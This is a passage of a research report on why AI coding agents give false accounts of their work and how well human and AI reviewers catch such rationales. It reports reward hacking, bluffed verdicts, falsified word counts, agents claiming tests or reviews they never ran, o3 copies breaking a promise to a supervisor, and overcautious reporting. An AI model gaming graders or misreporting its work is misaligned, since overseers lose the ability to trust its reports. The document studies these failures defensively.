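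### Rewards for sounding finished

AI companies train coding agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For software tasks, test results are widely regarded as the most reliable score, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026). But tests check only the code, so if a patch passes and the whole attempt gets one score, training also reinforces the agent's final report, even if it describes a check the agent never ran.

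Smyth and colleagues point out that a single score doesn't by itself favour false reports, since a true report on a passing patch earns the same score. The problem arises when the grader also reads the report and can't verify it. Halstead and Westover describe a model that has solved a problem with a different method from the one the user requested. It could start over, admit using a different method, or claim to have followed the instructions. Other things being equal, a grader that can't see the model's reasoning would score the false claim highest. The same argument would apply to "all tests pass" if the grader couldn't see the commands.

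Tang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this kind of pressure is one reason for the growing share of inaccurate self-reports in their sessions. They say current rewards may favour working code and responses that sound complete, because honesty about the work is harder to measure.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may also be too easy. If a model does the work it reports on every task, training never separates doing the work from saying that it is done. The difference appears only later, on tedious tasks where saying so takes much less effort than doing the work. A grader that checks reports more carefully wouldn't solve this unless the training tasks also became harder.

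*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the effect appearing while training a model to simulate software environments by predicting what a command or tool would return. A second language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and these scores made up most of the reward. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

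In response, the developers based part of the reward on an automatic right-or-wrong check, required the judge to assess predictable content by exact match, and gave it only the prediction itself. They do not report how often the behaviour occurred before or after these changes. The simulator was also predicting tool output rather than reporting its own work, so the case shows that a judge can reward such phrases, but not how often coding agents learn them.

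### Experiments that changed the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide the clearest causal evidence in *Honesty Is a Race*. They asked small models whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input to prove it, which earned a reward *r* if the input made the function fail. Or it could answer "correct" and earn a reward *b* without any check. A model could therefore bluff by answering "correct" on a buggy function and always earn *b*.

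The training method, called GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt to expose the bug succeeds. The attempt earns *pr* on average and the bluff earns *b*. In a group of *n* answers, *k* of them bluffs, the bluff's average advantage over the group is

A = ((n − k) / n) × (b − pr)

This is positive when *b* is larger than *pr*. One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before training. Suppose both rewards are 1 and half of a group of eight answers are bluffs. Each bluff receives 1 and the honest attempts average 0.735, so the group average is 0.8675. Training reinforces the bluffs by 0.1325 and discourages the honest attempts by the same amount. To break even, the reward for a successful attempt would have to be about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

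The training runs broadly followed this rule. When *pr* was 0.95 times *b*, two code models learned to label at most 3% of buggy programs as buggy. When *pr* was twice *b*, both stayed honest. Raising *pr* to three times *b* caused a different error. The models caught 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct ones, down from 80% and 74% before training.

The same study helps to distinguish bluffing from misunderstanding. In another task, models had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules, and some training runs taught them to claim that it did when it didn't. Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity. In ten models that later ended up bluffing, the classifier still scored a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one 92% to 99% of the time. If the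 models had merely lost the ability to solve the puzzles, the classifier should not have been able to tell true cases from false ones so well.

The models were small and gave very short answers, and Bottman and Oblomkov ran each payoff on code only once or twice. They also designed the reward to encourage unchecked verdicts. The experiment shows that such a reward can teach a model to make false claims about code, but not that such rewards explain false claims in commercial agents' work reports.

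Højmark and colleagues used a much larger model but changed its beliefs about the reward instead of the reward itself. They trained two copies of an o3 version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use.

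| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a test where a model could falsify regulatory reports. The versions tested had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But the result suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend more on what it expects a grader to reward.

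### Different remedies for different causes

A remedy for one cause can leave the others untouched.

| Cause | Remedy | What the remedy would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text written from the plan or session | Write the description again from the final diff | Whether the tests ran, and what caused the bug |
| Stock phrases | Ask for the specific change in behaviour | Specific statements that are wrong |
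| Misjudged behaviour | Run the program on the input that caused the failure | Other inputs |
| Inaccurate account of reasoning | Ask for the evidence behind a diagnosis | The real reason for choosing the fix |
| Rewards for sounding finished | Score the report separately during training | Errors the model can't recognise |

A model given only the final diff can't copy abandoned steps from the session into its description. But the models in the Melbourne study worked only from finished diffs and still wrote many false messages. A description written from the diff would also need the session record for any claims about testing, including which version the agent tested. A direct test would have the same agent describe the same change twice, once from the session and once from the diff, and count the false claims in each.

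Running the program can show that the agent misjudged what the code does, as a search on the real page would have done for the 100-result limit. A test that the agent writes itself is less reliable. Cai and colleagues warn that a generated test can agree with the generated patch while both contradict what the developers intended.

To train GPT-5 to admit failure, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because it had no network access, and rewarded it for saying so. In OpenAI's coding test, GPT-5 gave deceptive responses 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3. In a sample representative of real use, an automatic monitor flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's. The two models also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

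The improvement also may not extend to tasks that are possible but tedious. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI introduced this training. In runs where the models left files unread, they falsely claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time, and 93.6% of the time they either made that claim or didn't mention the unread files.

Another approach rewards honesty separately. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model writes a "confession" after its main answer. Training scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a broken instruction doesn't lower the reward for the main answer. In one experiment OpenAI describes, a model had to meet word limits and learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts into its answer. The judge got worse at spotting violations as training went on, but the confessions became nearly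 100% accurate, even though an equally weak judge scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that honest admissions are easy to write and verify.

Counting words is much simpler than judging a bug fix. An agent might confess that it never ran the tests, but a confession is unlikely to help when the agent wrongly believes that the search page uses the new default.

A reward for honest reports also has to avoid encouraging excessive caution. Yang and colleagues propose comparing an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report on the same completed work. All three would get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one would get full credit for reporting. For the seven tooltips, the accurate report would list the six that work and mention the missing one, while the overcautious report would withdraw the whole claim. The code models that called half of all correct programs buggy had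 learned similar overcaution. Yang and colleagues haven't tested their proposal, and they warn that training against an imperfect detector could teach agents to evade it.

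## How often reviewers catch a false rationale

Microsoft began using GitHub's Copilot agent in dotnet/runtime, the repository for the core of the .NET software platform, on the day the agent launched in May 2025. On one of Copilot's first fixes there, a reviewer commented, "This seems like it's fixing the symptom rather than the underlying issue?" A thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quotes this question and three later comments from the same pull request. The first of those three only asked Copilot to take a look. The second explained that the new tests weren't running because Copilot hadn't added their file to the project, and the third reported that the tests were failing.

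"Added tests for the reported case" would have been an accurate description of that diff, but a reader would have assumed that the tests ran. The reviewer had to know what the build included to see that they didn't. The quoted comments show a reviewer doubting a fix, but none mentions Copilot's description, so they aren't evidence that a reviewer noticed a false description.

### What the catch rate measures

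The *catch rate* is the share of false rationales that reviewers noticed, out of all the false ones they saw:

catch rate = false rationales noticed / false rationales seen

Records from real projects show, at best, how many false descriptions reviewers caught. They don't show how many reviewers missed, because a false description that nobody notices leaves the same record as a true one. Suppose reviewers of 1,000 pull requests complain about 30 false descriptions. The catch rate is 75% if 40 descriptions were false, but 10% if 300 were.

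Researchers could label past descriptions themselves to find how many were false. But a reviewer who noticed an error and didn't think it worth mentioning would still count as having missed it. Merge decisions don't help much either, since maintainers reject pull requests for many other reasons.

If two people review the same pull requests separately, the overlap in what they find gives a rough estimate of how many false descriptions both missed. Say one finds 20 false descriptions and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If that rate holds for all false descriptions, there are 30 in total, and the pair missed 5. But both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors, which makes the estimated catch rate too high. Reviewers on GitHub can also usually read each other's comments, so their reviews may not be separate.

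Researchers can avoid these problems by planting a known number of mismatches. Zhang and colleagues altered the commit messages themselves, so they could report catch rates for language models. Such a test also needs to include accurate descriptions, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch 100% of the mismatches.

No published study appears to have measured how often human reviewers catch false rationales for bug or security fixes. The available evidence comes from records of real reviews, experiments on related tasks, and tests of AI reviewers.

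### Ten months of Copilot's pull requests

Microsoft's report on its first ten months with the agent covers 878 pull requests in dotnet/runtime up to 22 March 2026. Maintainers had merged 535 of them and closed 253, and 90 were still open. They later reverted 3 of the 535 (0.6%), compared with 33 of 4,251 other merged pull requests (0.8%).

The low revert rate suggests that the code works, but it is little evidence of whether the descriptions are accurate. Maintainers revert a change when it causes trouble, and a working patch with a false or incomplete description, like the kernel one, may never cause any.

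The number of comments suggests that people did examine Copilot's work. Its merged pull requests received 16.5 comments on average, while people's received 12.4. But these counts include automatic messages and Copilot's own replies. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the 5,083 comments that people had written on the merged pull requests, which comes to about 9.5 each:

| Type of comment | Share |
|---|---|
| Specific changes to the code | 45.3% |
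| General discussion | 20.9% |
| Questions asking for an explanation | 7.8% |
| Failed builds or tests | 4.6% |
| Requests for more tests | 1.9% |
| Doubts about the overall approach | 1.8% |

The other six categories include approvals, formatting and commands to the test system. None of the twelve is for descriptions that misstate the change. Complaints about such descriptions could have been sorted into questions or general discussion. The report also acknowledges that an AI may be biased when it sorts comments about AI. People left no comments on 62 merged pull requests. Most of these were simple, and their reviewers may have checked the text carefully, but there is no way to tell from the records.

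Closed pull requests are no better as evidence that reviewers catch false rationales. Of the 253 closed pull requests, 112 expired after 30 days without activity because nobody had reviewed them. Another 56 changed no lines of code. Maintainers merged no pull requests of this kind, but they can reject an empty diff without reading its description.

In January 2026 Stephen Toub, the maintainer who wrote the report, asked Copilot to remove two obsolete constants from the whole repository. Copilot searched only part of it and left many occurrences in the tests. Toub noticed and told it to search everywhere. Someone who saw only the diff could easily have believed the job was complete, because the diff showed a long list of correct removals and didn't include the files where the constants remained.

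Another fix concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The decoder wrongly reported that there wasn't enough room for its output if the input contained spaces. Copilot fixed the reported case, reviewers asked for more tests, and the team merged the patch. Other variations of the bug were found only because the developer who had reported it kept looking, and that developer reopened the issue. Copilot's change was correct for the reported case, but a description such as "Fix handling of whitespace" would have overstated what it fixed.

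The team doesn't rely on reviewers to notice false claims about speed. Copilot sometimes wrote that a change doubled performance without having measured it. Maintainers now require benchmark results before merging any performance change, whoever wrote it, and Copilot can ask an existing program called EgorBot to run the benchmarks on dedicated machines. In one case the results were disappointing, and Copilot analyzed the change further and found that its approach was flawed. But most claims in a rationale can't be checked by a similar measurement.

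New tests need particular care. About two-thirds of the lines that Copilot added in merged pull requests were test code, and Toub warns that it sometimes writes tests that treat existing wrong behaviour as correct. "Added tests, all passing" would be true of such a patch, but a developer who later fixed the bug would see those tests fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

Copilot's text was sometimes the most useful part of a pull request. When Toub had it try a new data structure, Copilot warned in the description against merging because the structure didn't suit the purpose, and Toub closed the pull request. The repository's instructions also state that Copilot runs on Linux, so, according to the report, it may say that it couldn't test the Windows code and suggest that a person do so.

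Time limits how much of this checking people can do. Toub opened nine pull requests from a phone during one flight and estimated that careful review would take 30 to 60 minutes each, or 4.5 to 9 hours in all. Two people wrote 36% of the human comments on Copilot's pull requests. Reviewers under that pressure have more reason to rely on the description, but the report doesn't measure whether they do.

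### People judging wrong programs

The closest measure of a human catch rate comes from a 2024 experiment that tested programs rather than explanations. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people only a few minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are expected to prefer. The training didn't make the model better at the programming tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

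The researchers could measure this because they knew which programs were wrong. The result shows that the same reviewers can catch fewer errors if training makes wrong answers more convincing. It doesn't give a catch rate for current reviewers, because the models are now old and real reviewers can often take longer. Bottman and Oblomkov later studied the training side of the same problem in experiments on small code models.

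In a smaller study, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2024), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues observed 17 people working with an AI assistant that suggested code. One participant relied on a code comment describing behaviour the code didn't have. This is the same mistake as believing a commit message's false claim that `set_name` rejects long names, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

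Some participants used an editor that displayed the program's values as it ran. The researchers found that this could reduce both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust of the AI's code, because checking what the code did took less effort. A reviewer of the `snprintf` patch with this display could type in a 40-character name and see a shortened name and a return value of 40. That would reveal that a claimed length check didn't exist, even to a reviewer who didn't know how `snprintf` works.

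### Reading the code before the description

Every pull request in dotnet/runtime now also gets an automatic AI review, and the team has written separate instructions for a more thorough one. Under these instructions, which draw on more than 43,000 comments by maintainers, the AI reviewer is supposed to read the code before the description, the linked bug reports and other people's comments. The stated reason is *anchoring*, the tendency to stick too closely to the first account one hears.

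The reviewer works in this order:

1. It reads the diff, the surrounding code and any code that calls the changed functions, and checks the recent history of the files.
2. It writes down what the program did before, what it does now, why somebody might want the change, and what problems it sees.
3. Only then does it read the description and the bug report, treating them as "claims to verify, not facts to accept".
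4. Where its own account and the description differ, it investigates further. A problem that the description doesn't mention counts as more likely to be real, not less.

The last rule is the opposite of Rostedt's inference from silence, which let the kernel patch through. An AI reviewer following these instructions should have listed the removal before learning that the message didn't mention it.

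The order should help with some kinds of false rationale much more than others. For the `snprintf` patch, it would work roughly like this:

| False account | What an independent reading would reveal |
|---|---|
| The function returns an error for long names | The reviewer has already written that it cuts them short, so the contradiction is plain |
| No mention of the new return value | The reviewer has already listed the new value and can see that the description omits it |
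| The crash came from a missing zero byte | The code points to an unlimited copy, but the reviewer needs the bug report to be sure |
| The agent tested a 40-character name | Nothing, because the code can't show whether the test ran |

The instructions also tell the reviewer to read well beyond the diff, and they describe diff-only review as the main cause of missed problems and false alarms. That advice applies to the failed security fixes in which nothing called the new check. On the symptom question from May 2025, the instructions say that if a change treats a symptom and nobody has investigated the cause, the reviewer must not approve it just because the code looks fine.

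One rule, meant to avoid false alarms, works against the others. Under it, the reviewer should trust the author's knowledge of the codebase and assume that an odd pattern is intentional if it is consistent with the rest of the repository. This makes sense when the author is an experienced maintainer, but for a patch written by a model it relies on the assumption that somebody deliberately chose everything in the diff, which failed in the kernel.

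The instructions give no figures for how much the order helps. An AI reviewer may also form an independent view and then readily abandon it when a confident description disagrees. This risk is evidently why the instructions include a warning not to soften findings because a description sounds reasonable. Only a test could show whether a model follows that warning.

### What AI reviewers add and get wrong

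An AI reviewer can catch a false rationale, but its own comments can also be false. Tantithamthavorn, Charoenwet and their co-authors built *HalluJudge* to find review comments that the diff doesn't support. They had the software company Atlassian's AI reviewer comment on 97 merged pull requests from the company's projects, using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5. People judged 32 of the 143 comments (22%) to be misaligned with the code change.

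In one example, a diff changes how a program looks up a user, so that it no longer waits for the answer. The AI reviewer warns of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input. The diff contains no database commands and doesn't change how the program builds them. The warning sounds competent and would be sensible for some other patch. A developer who takes it seriously will search for a problem that the change didn't create, and have less time to compare the description with the code.

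In HalluJudge, another model scores the comment against the diff from 0 (fully aligned) to 4 (completely misaligned). In the most successful version, the model argues both that the comment fits and that it doesn't, matches each claim to lines of the diff, and then decides. This version had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.85 each with Gemini 3, and an F1 of 0.76 with GPT-5.1. A plain request for a score did almost as well, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.75, and cost less than one cent per comment.

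The recall of 0.85, like the other published figures, is more likely to be an average over the misaligned and aligned comments than a catch rate. Catching 27 of the 32 misaligned comments would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88, so no whole number gives 0.85. If the average is weighted by the number of comments of each kind, the recall is the share of all comments that the model classified correctly. A program that accepted every comment would then score 0.78, because 111 of the 143 were aligned, and GPT-5.1 would do worse than that with all four versions of the prompt.

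On the same assumption, the best version caught 18 to 23 of the 32 misaligned comments (56% to 72%) and raised 7 to 13 false alarms. It would still be useful as a filter, but it would miss more misaligned comments than readers would expect from the headline figure.

A second test compared HalluJudge's verdicts with the reactions of Atlassian's developers, who can give a comment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The evidence that the two agree is weak, although the *HalluJudge* paper describes them as well aligned. Depending on the model and prompt, 67% to 72% of the comments that HalluJudge accepted had a thumbs-up, compared with 66% of all comments with a reaction (370 of 557). HalluJudge also rejected between 35% and 47% of the comments that developers liked. A thumbs-down doesn't prove that a comment is false either, since an accurate comment may be trivial or annoying.

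Using the diff as the only standard has a more basic problem. HalluJudge treats a claim as unsupported if it refers to something outside the diff. But in the InLong case, the useful comment would have been that a fourth operation, which wasn't in the developers' patch, still lacked a permission check. A strict filter might remove the comment that could have closed the hole. The dotnet/runtime instructions are better suited to such cases because they direct the reviewer to the rest of the program, though that takes more time and computing.

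Filters can also hide correct remarks about wording. In February 2026 Toub submitted *Fix incorrect atomic loop optimization when body contains backtracking* (stephentoub, 2026), a repair to .NET's code for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pull request added a check, with a comment describing it as a check for "variable-width loops". Copilot's automatic reviewer pointed out that the check actually tests whether the number of repetitions can vary. This is different from variable width because a loop that repeats exactly three times can still match text of different lengths.

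The review system placed this remark in a section for comments "suppressed due to low confidence", and the discussion shows no reply to it before the merge. The error was a small one in a code comment on a maintainer's own patch, not an unfaithful rationale by a model. But the case shows that an AI reviewer's catch rate depends on both what the model detects and what the system displays. If the model detects 80% of false statements and the system displays half of those, the developer sees only 40%. Lowering the confidence threshold would display more of them, but also more false warnings about SQL injection.

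The results for FaithDetector and MetaReJ don't show how well an AI reviewer would detect false rationales in an ordinary review. Those programs only had to find false text, while a reviewer that also has to decide whether to merge a patch may give the text much less attention.

### An experiment that would give the rate

A direct test would keep the diff the same and change only the description, as in the `set_name` example. Researchers could start with real bug and security fixes whose causes and effects they have verified, and write five descriptions for each. One would be faithful, and the other four would each contain a different error: a phantom change, a wrong root cause, a test that never ran, or an undisclosed change.

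Each reviewer would see a given diff only once, with a randomly chosen description. Half of the descriptions should be faithful, and some of the patches should be broken, so that reviewers can't assume the code is fine or the description is false. Reviewers would have the repository and the bug report, as they would at work. For claims about testing, some would also have the agent's trajectory, because without it they could catch a false claim only by asking for evidence or rerunning the test.

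If researchers ask reviewers "Does this description match the code?", they measure how well people can find a mismatch when they are looking for one. To measure what happens in practice, they should ask for an ordinary review and a decision on whether to merge. A catch would count only if the reviewer identified the specific error, not if they rejected the patch for its formatting or said only that the description was unclear. Afterwards, the researchers could ask what the reviewer had noticed but not written down, since a reviewer may see an error without mentioning it.

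The number of reviews needed is manageable. Near a catch rate of 50%, the margin of error for *n* independent reviews is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which is 10 percentage points for n = 96. Four kinds of error would therefore need 384 reviews with a false description, and as many again with a faithful one, for a total of 768. Toub needed about 10 minutes to review one of Copilot's small fixes. At that pace the whole experiment would take 128 hours, less than the 178 hours that Nguyen Tung and colleagues' labellers spent on repair explanations. Reviews by the same person aren't fully independent, so a careful study would need somewhat more of them, spread over many reviewers.

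Researchers could use a second random assignment to test the advice on anchoring. One group of reviewers would read the description first, another would write their own account of the code before reading it, and a third would get no description. If the first group missed more defects in the code than the third, the false description would be harming their review of the code as well as misinforming them about the change. The same materials would work for AI reviewers at a far lower cost, and researchers could count every suppressed comment.
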